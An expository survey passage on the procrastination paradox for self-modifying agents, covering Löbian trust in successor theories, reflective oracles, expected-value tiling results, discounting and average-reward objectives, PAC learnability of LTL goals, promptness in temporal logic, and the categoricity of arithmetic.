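In any model of T₀, some agent presses the button, but that agent's number is nonstandard. T₀ also proves, by calculation, that agent 0 waits, that agent 1 waits, and so on for each ordinary number. T₀ is therefore ω-inconsistent, as PA + H is. Like H, E(1) is a halting claim, since it states that a search through the agents, starting from agent 1, eventually finds one that presses. The theories are not even Σ₁-sound, because they prove that some agent will press the button, which is false.

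The proof requires that some formula of arithmetic define the series, since otherwise Tₙ could not refer to the later theories. This requirement excludes nothing of practical interest, because an agent must be able to compute its successor's theory to build the successor.

### The same delay with probabilities

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the paradox does not depend on formal proof and arises whenever an agent has enough trust in its successor's reasoning. Their main evidence is a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. The system was meant to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but the paradox occurs in it in almost the same form.

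Reflective oracles give a simpler version. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than q?", even if M consults the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why such an oracle must sometimes answer at random. A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and at that value the rules allow either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that an oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once.

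Suppose each agent in an infinite sequence can consult the oracle. Program Bᵢ is supposed to output 1 if agent i or a later agent presses the button. It combines agent i's action with the oracle's prediction of Bᵢ₊₁'s output. Let bᵢ be the probability that Bᵢ outputs 1. If bᵢ₊₁ is less than 1, agent i must press, because its press might make a difference. If bᵢ₊₁ is 1, agent i may press or not.

Suppose bᵢ is less than 1. Then bᵢ₊₁ is also less than 1, because Bᵢ outputs 1 whenever Bᵢ₊₁ does. Agent i must therefore press, which makes bᵢ equal to 1 and contradicts the assumption. So bᵢ is 1 for every i, and the oracle gives "someone presses eventually" a probability of 1. But then no agent has to press, and the rules allow all of them never to press.

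The probability can be 1 even if nobody presses, because the definition of Bᵢ then requires only that bᵢ equal bᵢ₊₁. Any constant value satisfies this, and the agents' rule excludes every value except 1. An ordinary computer calculating B₀ would call B₁, then B₂, and so on, and never finish, but the oracle does return an answer. Temporal logic avoids the problem by defining F p as the smallest solution of the equation "p is true now, or F p is true at the next step". When p never happens, the smallest solution is false everywhere. The oracle instead returns the largest solution, which is true everywhere.

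Like the series of theories, this version has a chain of reliance that never reaches an actual press, but it doesn't involve nonstandard numbers.

### Solutions that limit what the agents trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a series of theories that comes to an end. Let U₀ be ZFC, and let each Uₙ₊₁ be Uₙ plus the trust schema for Uₙ. Fallenstein and Soares note that all these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal (a certain very large infinite set). An agent that uses U₇ can justify building one that uses U₆, and so on down to U₀. This argument can't justify any further rewrites after the seventh.

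A robot that starts with U₇ and goes down one level each morning waits seven times, the most its starting level allows. On the eighth morning it has only ZFC, in which it cannot prove that a later robot will press, so it presses.

The levels can continue past the finite numbers to the infinite ordinals, the first of which is ω. An agent at level ω trusts the theories at all finite levels, so when it builds its first successor it must choose a finite number of remaining rewrites, but that number can be as large as it likes. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the rewrites still run out if the agent starts at a higher ordinal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* explains that theories extended step by step along genuine notations for ordinals stay true if the first one is true. If the notations only appear to denote ordinals, the theories may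 be inconsistent.

Fallenstein's note, which reports joint work with Christiano, keeps the series infinite and reduces the trust. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". Each theory has one axiom in addition to PA:

Tₙ = PA + "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

Suppose ZFC is consistent. For any particular n, PA proves ψ(n) by direct calculation, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA cannot prove the general statement that ψ(n) holds for all n, since that would prove ZFC consistent, and this limitation keeps the series from contradicting itself.

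The proof that T₀ is consistent begins by supposing, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. There is then a smallest n for which ψ(n) is false. The extra axiom of Tₙ has a false condition, which PA can refute, so Tₙ is equivalent to PA. That makes Tₙ₋₁ equivalent to PA + "PA is consistent", and so on up to T₀ in finitely many steps. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it is inconsistent. Each extra axiom is therefore true,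 and all the theories are sound.

An agent that trusts a theory to be consistent can trust its proofs of a limited class of sentences, the "for all" or Π₁ sentences, which state that every number passes a test that a bounded calculation can decide. If such a sentence is false, some number fails the test, and PA can prove this by checking that number. A consistent theory that extends PA therefore never proves a false "for all" sentence. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", provided that a bounded calculation can decide whether the world has survived up to a given time. An agent with that goal can approve an unlimited succession of agents. "Somebody presses the button at some time" is instead a "there is" sentence, which no finite stretch of waiting can refute. The two kinds of goal correspond to safety and liveness properties.

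If agents with Fallenstein's theories do take on the task of pressing the button, they at least cannot put off pressing it forever. An agent waits only if it has a proof that a later agent will press the button, and because the theories are sound, a later agent will.

An agent with T₀ can justify building an agent with T₁, but it cannot justify building one with T₀. This makes the series useful even though T₀ contains all the other theories, since each theory proves every "for all" sentence that the next one proves, including the next one's extra axiom. Rejecting a theory because a stronger one exists would rule out every sound theory, because adding the statement "T₀ is consistent" to T₀ makes a stronger theory, and the same is true of any other sound theory. Fallenstein also shows that the loss of strength levels off. Proof theorists measure the strength of a theory by an ordinal, and since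 ordinals cannot go down forever, all the theories from some point on have the same one.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to goals that involve a total reward. The reward at each step t lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γₜ reduces the weight of later steps so that the factors have a finite sum. Let uₜ be the expected reward from a proposed action and vₜ the expected reward from the fallback. The claim that the action is at least as good compares two infinite sums, but an equivalent claim compares finite ones. For all T and T′,

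(sum of γₜuₜ up to T) + (sum of γₜ after T) ≥ (sum of γₜvₜ up to T′).

The left side assumes that the action earns the full reward at every step after T, and the right side assumes that the fallback earns nothing after T′. If the action is worse, the left side will be smaller than the right for some T and T′, even though both assumptions favor the action. If the rewards and discount factors are computable fractions, with a sum that is also a computable fraction, each comparison is a finite calculation, so the claim is a "for all" sentence.

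Suppose, for instance, that the robot earns 1 at every step while the button is down, that the button stays down after a press, and that the discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Pressing now earns 1/2 + 1/4 in the first two steps. Waiting earns nothing in the first step and at most 1/2 in all the later ones. With T = 0 and T′ = 1, the comparison is 1/2 ≥ 3/4, which is false. A finite calculation has refuted the claim that waiting is as good as pressing, and the robot presses. This robot no longer has the original goal, however, since it now cares when the press comes. (Discounting works because it makes very late events almost irrelevant to the total.)

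Weaver tries to keep both the infinite succession and the open-ended goal. He adds a predicate for "assertible", meaning roughly that a perfect rational justification exists. Every true sentence is assertible, but the system has no axiom that every assertible sentence is true, which lets a theory prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Agent 1 may act if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that ..."). Agent 2 needs κ₂ repetitions, where κ₂ = κ₁ − 1, and so on forever. No ordinary natural number can go down by 1 forever, but the equations are consistent by the compactness argument, and the constants behave like the nonstandard numbers c, c − 1, c − 2 and so on. Weaver remarks that the earlier constructions for endless successions also have "a nonstandard flavor" and that this is probably unavoidable. The derivation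 is still valid if each agent only activates the next one, so it does not seem to guarantee that any agent ever works on the goal.

### Whether an endless succession matters

The paradox requires an endless succession of agents, which no real office will have. A related objection is that the robot's argument is mistaken because it is an induction with no base case. Each agent shows that the button will be pressed if its successor is justified in relying on later agents, but no agent shows that this reliance ever ends. If the succession is well-founded, meaning that no chain of successors goes on forever, some agent has no successor to rely on and presses the button.

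Both points are correct, and the finite hierarchy of theories illustrates the second. But a designer has to build in an end to the succession, which limits the number of rewrites. A well-founded succession may also be very long. An agent at level ω could pick a successor with a billion levels left, and the button would then stay unpressed for a billion mornings.

The first point is less reassuring than it seems, because an agent can reason as if time were endless even when it isn't. Specifications commonly use infinite runs as an abstraction, and a robot's axioms may well include "there is always a next morning". If the office closes for good after a thousand mornings, the robot will have waited a thousand times without anyone pressing the button, acting from the first morning on a theorem that was false.

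Some defenders of the paradox reply instead that people see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, even in the infinite case, so a formal system that recommends waiting fails to capture part of human reasoning. This reply is weaker because many decision rules go wrong when there are infinitely many chances to act, and it is not obvious that a good theory of agents must handle all of them.

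The objection therefore refutes the prediction that a real machine will wait forever. It doesn't rescue the full trust schema, because an endless series of theories that adopt the schema proves false halting claims however long the agents last. The trouble comes from combining an endless succession with full trust and an "eventually" goal. Fallenstein's sound series shows that an endless succession is harmless on its own. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) nevertheless favours finite limits. It studies agents that accept a change to themselves only after verifying it, and concludes that self-reference causes a failure which better measures of success cannot remove. Restricting the agents to bounded evaluation and finitely many proposed changes removes it.

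### Trust based on expected value

Most recent work on successive agents no longer requires proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. It defines trust without mentioning proofs, so that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them never wants its later selves to lose them.

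Their agents choose actions by expected utility. A policy lists an action for every possible observation, and a self-modifying action overwrites entries in the list. They prove that if an agent picks its whole policy at once and its utility depends only on outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because some policy without it behaves the same way and is just as good. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that chooses everything at once has no later agent to trust.

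Their main theorem covers an agent that decides about each observation as it comes. The agent knows the rule by which it will choose its later actions, but not which actions those will be. Under five assumptions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the agent can estimate how good its best later action will be without knowing which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call the assumption rather strong.

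The theorem's set-up rules out endless delay. Demski and colleagues assume that every policy has a definite outward behaviour once all its self-modifications have taken effect, which excludes loops of self-modification that never settle. The main theorem further restricts a self-modifying action to changing one entry, which cannot itself be a self-modification. They expect to relax this limit but not to remove it. They point out that an agent that learns from experience never observes the result of an infinite chain of self-modifications at any finite time. Similarly, the owner of the procrastinating robot never reaches a day on which the delay has visibly failed.

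Reflective oracles avoid Löb's theorem but do not by themselves avoid the paradox. In *Seeking Collaborators*, written in late 2024, Demski describes them as a kind of prophecy that lets an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. This makes trust too easy, because the agent can know its successor's every action in advance, while the hard case is a successor too complex to predict. In the comments, Demski reports having lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look "much less suspicious".

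Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying programs should attach a proof to each modification, so that properties of the whole system remain provable. This need not run into the Löbian obstacle if the proofs concern fixed properties of the new code. The obstacle arises when a proof has to show that every proof the modified program will later accept is sound.

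Since 2025, Demski and others have been making the probabilistic results less idealised. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces the assumption about the best later action with an error that averages out to zero as the agent learns. According to Demski's *understanding trust project update* of January 2026, a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, instead of treating self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are certain.

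Demski's research profile, *Abram Demski*, describes a further shift from perfecting decision theory towards something closer to what AI companies do. The new model has two logical inductors, which are procedures that assign probabilities to mathematical and other statements and improve them over time, often long before a proof is available. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents AI progress. The problem is to work out when the first should trust the second.

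## Goals without a deadline in planning and learning

The procrastination paradox depends on an agent that reasons about its own successors. Ordinary planning can also lead to endless delay, even when all the agent's beliefs are correct, because a sequence of successful behaviours can converge to one that fails.

### Behaviours that converge to never pressing

Let bₙ be the behaviour in which the robot waits until step n and then presses the wall button, and let b∞ be the behaviour in which it never presses. Someone who watches only the first n steps cannot distinguish b∞ from bₙ₊₁ or any later behaviour in the sequence, so the sequence converges to b∞ step by step. Every bₙ satisfies F press, but b∞ does not. All the steps are ordinary ones, so the example does not depend on nonstandard time.

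Alpern and Schneider describe this with topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits. Each basic open set consists of all the behaviours that begin with a given finite stretch, and an open set is any union of basic open sets. Every behaviour in an open set therefore has a finite beginning that guarantees its membership. A closed set is the complement of an open set, and it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. A dense set has a member in every non-empty open set. The safety properties are exactly the closed sets, and the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets.

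If every behaviour in a convergent sequence has a safety property, the limit therefore has it too. If the limit violated the property, the violation would show up by some finite step, and the later behaviours in the sequence, which agree with the limit up to that step, would violate it too. "Eventually press the button" (F press) can hold for every behaviour in the sequence and still fail at the limit. Because F press is dense, the smallest safety property that contains it is the one that every behaviour has, so the part of F press that a finite observation could enforce requires nothing.

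Convergence is harmless by itself, since a robot that follows b₅₀ presses the button at step 50. It becomes a problem when the robot has a reason to prefer later behaviours in the sequence to earlier ones.

### A payoff that grows with delay

Suppose that pressing a button after t steps gives a reward of t. Let bₜ be the behaviour of pressing after t steps, and b∞ the behaviour of never pressing. The reward grows without limit along the sequence b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, but b∞ gives no reward. No behaviour is best, because pressing one step later always gives a higher reward and never pressing gives none.

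A robot that compares pressing now with what it could get by waiting will always wait. Each comparison is correct, because a later press would bring a larger reward. The robot's mistake is to value waiting by the rewards of plans it will never carry out. A robot that picked a number in advance and kept to it would receive a reward of that size, although it could not justify picking that number over the next one up.

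An agent may put off acting forever even when the payoff is limited. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) considers an agent that receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k if it first acts at step k. If the agent lives for m steps, it does best to wait until step m. An agent with an infinite lifespan therefore never acts and earns nothing, though it could have earned a reward arbitrarily close to 1. This case is milder than the one with unlimited payoffs, because an agent that acts at step 100 earns 0.99 and could gain less than 0.01 more by waiting longer.

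Planning only a short way ahead can also fail. Suppose the agent looks two steps ahead. At step k, acting now gives a reward of (k − 1)/k and acting at the next step gives k/(k + 1), which is larger, so the agent plans to wait one step and then act. At the next step it makes the same comparison and postpones the action again.

The robot can use randomness to get the button pressed. If pressing after t steps gives a reward of t, it can toss a fair coin at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and press at the first heads. It then presses with probability 1, and its expected reward is 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + ..., which is infinite. But a robot that made every toss one step later would get 1 more however the coin landed, even though ordinary arithmetic gives both robots the same infinite expectation. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes to measure such sums with hyperreal numbers, which extend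 the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. By that measure, the robot that tosses later has the higher expected reward. The method can rank the two robots, but it can't identify a best strategy because none exists.

### What a discount factor costs

If a press instead earns a reward of 1 whenever it comes, and the robot discounts by 0.99 per step, then a first press at step k is worth 0.99ᵏ. A press at step 1 is worth 0.99, at step 100 about 0.37, and at step 1,000 about 0.00004. Never pressing is worth 0. As k grows, the behaviour approaches never pressing and its value approaches 0, so the value no longer drops suddenly at the limit.

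An objective gives every infinite behaviour a score. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, call an objective uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two behaviours with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. For the discounted button and ε = 0.01, H is 459, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. "Eventually press", scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, has no such horizon for any ε below 1.

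Discounting makes late success count almost as failure. Suppose the robot must choose between a press that is certain to come at step 1,000 and a gamble with a one in 20,000 chance of a press at step 1 and no press otherwise. The gamble is worth about 0.00005 and the certain press about 0.00004, so the robot gambles. An owner who wanted the button pressed at some time would find this absurd. A discount factor closer to 1 only moves the problem to longer tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Alur and colleagues that no translation of "eventually reach this state" into discounted rewards always preserves the best policies, or even the near-best ones.

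Hutter measures an agent's farsightedness by its effective horizon, the number of steps that carry half of the remaining discount weight. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is 69 steps. He points out that a horizon of five moves is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess, and that every horizon is too short for some task.

Discounting also fails to stop the delay if rewards grow fast enough. When a press at step t gives a reward of t, the discounted reward t × 0.99ᵗ is largest at steps 99 and 100, so the robot presses. If the reward instead grows by 2% per step, each step of delay multiplies the discounted reward by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, so the robot waits forever.

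Hutter prefers weights that fall more slowly, such as 1/(k(k + 1)) for step k. An agent with these weights has an effective horizon of k steps at step k, so it looks further ahead as it gets older, and it doesn't keep changing its plans. This removes the need to fix one timescale in advance. But late events still get less weight than early ones, so these weights also fail to reflect that the owner doesn't care when the press comes.

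### Agents that maximise average reward

An agent can avoid discounting by maximising its average reward per step over an infinite future. Suppose the button stays down once the robot has pressed it, and the robot receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it presses at step t, its average over the first m steps is (m − t)/m, which approaches 1 as m grows, whatever t is. Delaying the press by a billion steps does not change the long-run average, which is 0 only if the robot never presses the button. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* makes the general point that changing finitely many terms does not affect an infinite average.

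The robot therefore loses nothing at any step by waiting one more, so it has a reason to press eventually but no reason to press now. Hutter thinks this indifference to timing may be acceptable over a finite life but could be catastrophic over an infinite one. The hyperreal sums of *Evaluating the Infinite* would restore a preference for pressing earlier without discounting, since pressing at step 1 instead of step 1,000 adds 999 to the infinite total.

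A reward received only once does not affect the long-run average. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward at each step depends only on the car's move at that step, a car that visits once and then stays away forever has the same long-run average as one that never visits, because from some point on they make the same moves. No such reward can therefore make visiting exactly once the only optimal behaviour. The remedy is a reward machine, a reward rule with a small memory, which counts the visits and gives a reward of 1 at every step after the first visit unless a second one occurs. The car must then visit the station to get any reward, but it can still delay the visit for any finite time without lowering its average.

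### What experience cannot guarantee

Unlike the agents discussed so far, a reinforcement learning agent doesn't know the probabilities in its environment, so it learns a policy by trial and error. Researchers often give such agents goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), which contains the operators X, F and G, and ask for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked which of these goals an agent can learn with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. For a chosen tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula must be within ε of the best possible chance, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

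Their central example can be retold with two levers. Each pull of one lever opens the way to the button with probability p, and each pull of the other permanently blocks the way with probability p. Otherwise, a pull does nothing. The robot doesn't know which lever is which, but it can restart the environment any number of times while learning. The best policy always pulls the lever that opens the way, and it reaches the button with probability 1 however small p is.

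1. After N pulls, the chance that neither lever has yet done anything is (1 − p)ᴺ. In that case the robot has learned nothing that tells the levers apart.
2. Whatever policy it then adopts, its chance of success with the levers one way round and its chance with the levers swapped add up to 1. A policy that is nearly optimal in one arrangement is therefore bad in the other.
3. So in at least one arrangement, the robot ends up with a bad policy with a probability of at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2.
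4. To keep this below δ, N must be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that means at least 161 pulls if p is 0.01, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The robot doesn't know p, so no number of pulls is enough for every environment it might be in.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that after some fixed number of steps every behaviour has definitely succeeded or failed. "The light is on now and at the next step" is finitary, but "eventually reach the button" and the safety property "never block the way" are not. The safety property has a jump in the other direction, because behaviours that first block the way at step 1, 2, 3 and so on all fail, yet they converge to a behaviour that never blocks it and so succeeds. A yes-or-no goal has no jump in either direction only if it is finitary.

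The general proof uses such jumps. For every goal that isn't finitary, there is a repeating behaviour that would succeed if it went on forever but could turn into a failure after any number of repetitions, or the same with success and failure swapped. The proof builds a pair of environments around this behaviour in which satisfying the goal is equivalent to reaching the button in the lever example.

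The theorem concerns worst cases, so Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms. In an environment similar to the one with the levers, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and gave the algorithms between 10 and 100,000 samples. For each value of p, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose towards 1 as the number of samples increased. But the number needed for a 90% chance rose steeply as p fell, and in practice nobody would know p, so they couldn't tell how many samples they needed.

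The theorem does not apply to discounted goals. Yang and colleagues (2023) prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, by cutting the task off at the horizon H and applying a known algorithm for tasks of fixed length. In the lever example, if p is one in a million and the discount factor is 0.99, the right lever has an expected value of only about 0.0001, because success will probably come too late to count for much, and the wrong lever has a value of 0. The guarantee therefore holds even if the robot chooses the wrong lever and never reaches the button, since that choice is within about 0.0001 of optimal.

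### Learning with more knowledge or without a time limit

Later work has mostly weakened either the goal or the guarantee. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) observes that many approaches learn only restricted, finite variants of LTL because the infinite ones are so difficult. An earlier algorithm by Ashok and colleagues keeps the goal "eventually" and, when its time runs out, returns a policy and the best ε it can guarantee. Yang and colleagues note that this ε may be 1, a bound that every policy meets.

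Another option is to give the learner some information about its environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) supplies a number T, called the ε-recurrence time. Any run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is long enough that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps has visited every state in such a group twice, so what the learner has seen by then is a good guide to what will happen forever. Given T, the algorithm needs only a polynomial number of samples. It treats any action that hasn't been tried often enough as if it led straight to success, so that the learner will try it.

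However, the designer has to know T. Perez and colleagues derive an upper limit for it from the number of states and the smallest transition probability. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 600 billion steps. That is a worst case, and many environments settle far sooner, but a designer who knows only the number of states and the smallest probability can't tell whether theirs does.

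The remaining approach drops the time limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses a reward machine to translate every LTL goal into an average-reward objective, then solves a series of discounted problems. As the discount factors approach 1, the learned policies become optimal in the limit. Palasamudram and colleagues object that this gives no insight into when good policies appear, and offer a method that works directly with the environment's probabilities.

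Their algorithm runs in stages. At stage k, it assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ and seeks a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. This assumption eventually becomes correct, and from then on each stage's guarantee is valid. The tolerance also eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best simple policies and the next best, so a policy within the tolerance must be optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and every policy the algorithm produces after some stage is optimal.

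The guarantee is that the learner's policies are eventually always optimal. It sets no deadline, so no finite record of bad policies could refute it. The stage from which the policies stay optimal depends on the smallest probability and on the gap between policies. The learner has access to neither, so it can't detect whether it has reached that stage. In experiments on standard benchmarks, however, optimal policies emerged quickly.

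### From "eventually" to "within a bound"

Engineers who verify a design know its transitions, so they can specify a limit on the delay. The formula F≤k p requires p to become true within k steps. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi explain in *From Liveness to Promptness* why designers often write F p ("eventually p") instead. The right k may depend on a design that doesn't exist yet, and a large k makes the specification unwieldy. Designers therefore use "eventually" as shorthand for "within some reasonable time".

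For the button alone, the shorthand is safe. Suppose a design has n states and presses the button on every possible run. If a run went more than n steps without pressing the button, it would visit some state twice, and the design could repeat that loop forever without pressing it. So the design must press the button within n steps on every run. A finite-state design that could produce all of b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on could also produce b∞, so it would fail verification.

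More complicated goals don't have this protection. Kupferman and colleagues give the example of a design with three states. A light is on in the first state, where the design can stay for any number of steps or forever. If it leaves, the light is off for one step in the second state, then on forever in the third. Every run satisfies FG light, "eventually the light is on for good", including the run that never leaves the first state. But no single bound k works for all runs, because the design can stay in the first state for k steps before the light goes off.

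Their logic, PROMPT-LTL, adds a "promptly" operator to LTL. A design satisfies a formula with this operator if every prompt event happens within k steps, for some k that is the same for all the design's runs. The designer doesn't have to specify k. To check this, Kupferman and colleagues imagine each run divided into alternating red and green blocks, and require every prompt event to happen within two blocks. Ordinary LTL can express this requirement and the condition that the colours keep alternating. It can't express a limit on the length of the blocks, but by the same looping argument as before, a controller with n states that meets these conditions can't produce a block longer than n + 1 steps. Every prompt event therefore happens within 2n + 2 steps. In the worst case, the complexity of checking a design or building one automatically is no higher than for ordinary LTL.

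A prompt goal can be impossible to meet even when the same goal without a bound can be met. Kupferman and colleagues describe a controller whose output must be on whenever an input signal is on, must go off when the signal first goes off, and must eventually stay on for good. Suppose the signal starts on. The controller can meet the "eventually" requirement by turning its output off for that one step and leaving it on at all other times. If "eventually" is replaced with "promptly", no controller succeeds, because whatever bound k is chosen, the environment can keep the signal on for more than k steps before turning it off.

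Where a bound does exist, it may be too large to be useful, because it can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. A lift that arrives within a billion steps still counts as prompt under this definition. An owner who wants a tighter guarantee has to choose a deadline of k steps, and the choice is often arbitrary. With k = 100, a robot that presses the button at step 101 fails as completely as one that never presses it. If later presses earn a higher reward, the robot will wait until step 100, and the owner could have had a higher reward by setting k = 101.

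## Whether axioms can single out the intended model

A deadline keeps the button press from falling at a nonstandard step, but somebody has to choose the deadline. An owner who would rather keep "eventually" might instead look for better axioms about steps that are true of 0, 1, 2 and so on but not of any structure with extra steps. F press would then be true only if the robot presses the button at a step it actually reaches.

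No axioms can distinguish two isomorphic structures, because the same sentences are true in both. Two structures are isomorphic if a one-to-one pairing of their elements matches zero with zero, successors with successors, sums with sums and products with products. The owner has no reason to care which is which, because a press at the fifth step of one is a press at the fifth step of the other. At best, axioms are categorical, which means that all their models are isomorphic.

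### The limits of first-order axioms

First-order axioms for the numbers are never categorical. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, is that a countable set of first-order sentences with an infinite model has a model of every infinite size. A set is countable if its members can be put in a numbered list. PA therefore has a model with as many elements as there are real numbers. The real numbers are not countable, but the ordinary numbers are, so the model must also contain nonstandard elements.

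Button and Walsh (2015) point out in *Structure and Categoricity* that no countable first-order theory with an infinite model is categorical, because it has models of different sizes and isomorphic models must have the same size. Excluding the uncountable models would still leave some nonstandard models that are countable.

### Dedekind's proof

Richard Dedekind, who published his account of the numbers in 1888, knew about the problem. Maddy and Väänänen (2022), in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*, quote a letter in which he asks how to cleanse a number system of "alien intruders", extra elements that have successors of their own. He refused to define a number as anything that counting up from the first element reaches in finitely many steps, because "finitely many" presupposes the numbers and so makes the definition viciously circular.

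He used sets instead. In modern terms, his solution is the induction axiom of second-order PA: every set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members contains every number. First-order PA has induction only for sets that some formula defines, and no formula defines the set of ordinary numbers. The second-order axiom applies to that set too. The set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so it contains every number, and there are no nonstandard ones.

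Dedekind also proved that any two structures N and N′ that satisfy these axioms are isomorphic.

1. Pair the zero of N with the zero of N′. Whenever x and x′ are a pair, pair their successors too. Include no other pairs.
2. The zero of N has exactly one partner, because zero is not a successor and so never gets a second one. If x has exactly one partner, so does its successor, because different elements have different successors. By induction in N, every element of N has exactly one partner.
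3. By the same argument in N′, every element of N′ has exactly one partner.

The pairing therefore matches zeros and successors. It also matches sums and products, because the successor operation determines them.

### What "every set" means

The proof assumes that "every set" covers all sets of elements, which logicians call the full reading. On Henkin's weaker reading, the phrase may cover only some of these sets, as long as they include every set that a formula defines. A structure with nonstandard numbers can then satisfy the induction axiom, because the sets covered do not include the set of its ordinary numbers. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, objects that using second-order formulas does not settle which reading is right.

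Picollo and Waxman (2023) argue in *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics* that people can use a proof system only if its proofs are finite and an algorithm can check them. The usual systems of this kind for second-order logic prove exactly what follows on Henkin's reading. By Gödel's theorems, no usable system proves everything that follows on the full reading and nothing else.

The problem with PA + H therefore returns. If second-order PA is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the axiom "second-order PA proves a contradiction". This axiom implies that a robot searching for that contradiction will press the button. The enlarged theory has no model under full semantics, but under Henkin semantics it has one in which the robot presses the button at a nonstandard step.

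Defining "every set" in set theory would not solve the owner's problem. First-order set theory has nonstandard models too, and in some of them "all sets of numbers" leaves out the set of ordinary numbers. Second-order set theory again leaves open which of the two readings is meant. Button and Walsh find the same problem in other extensions of first-order logic. Arithmetic becomes categorical with a quantifier for "there are finitely many", or with an infinitely long sentence stating that every number is 0, or the successor of 0, or the successor of that, and so on. But anyone who doubts that axioms can fix the meaning of "number" will have the same doubt about "finitely many" and "and so on".

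The omega-rule instead allows infinitely long proofs. It permits the conclusion "every number has property P" from the premises "0 has P", "1 has P", "2 has P" and so on. With this rule, PA proves every true sentence of arithmetic. For instance, it proves that the contradiction-searching robot never halts from the premises that the robot does not halt at step 0, at step 1 and so on. The only nonstandard models left agree with the ordinary numbers on every sentence, so they are harmless. However, nobody can finish or check a proof with infinitely many premises. A program could print the premises one by one, but its user would need a finite general proof to know that all of them will be true. The rule also requires one premise for each ordinary number, so it presupposes the numbers it was supposed to single out.

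### Putnam's argument and the replies to it

Putnam extends the problem from axioms to everything people say and observe. He considers theoretical constraints on the intended model, which are the sentences people accept and could include a complete science, and operational constraints, which are the results of measurements. Even an endless series of measurements would have only countably many results. A version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem provides a countable model that fits all the results and makes all the accepted sentences true. This model is unintended if there are really uncountably many real numbers. The sentence "the real numbers are uncountable" is still true in it, because the model does not contain a list of all its real numbers.

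A natural reply is that something besides theory and measurement connects words to things. For example, "cat" might refer to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answers that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. He argues that adding it still leaves unintended models, because "causes" can be reinterpreted like any other word.

Button and Walsh side with David Lewis, Timothy Bays and other critics of this answer. The causal constraint requires the model to assign to "cat" the animals that actually cause people to use the word, not merely to make some sentence about causes true. A model that assigns cherries to "cat" fails this test, whatever it assigns to "causes". This argument is convincing for cats but not for numbers, because numbers do not cause anything.

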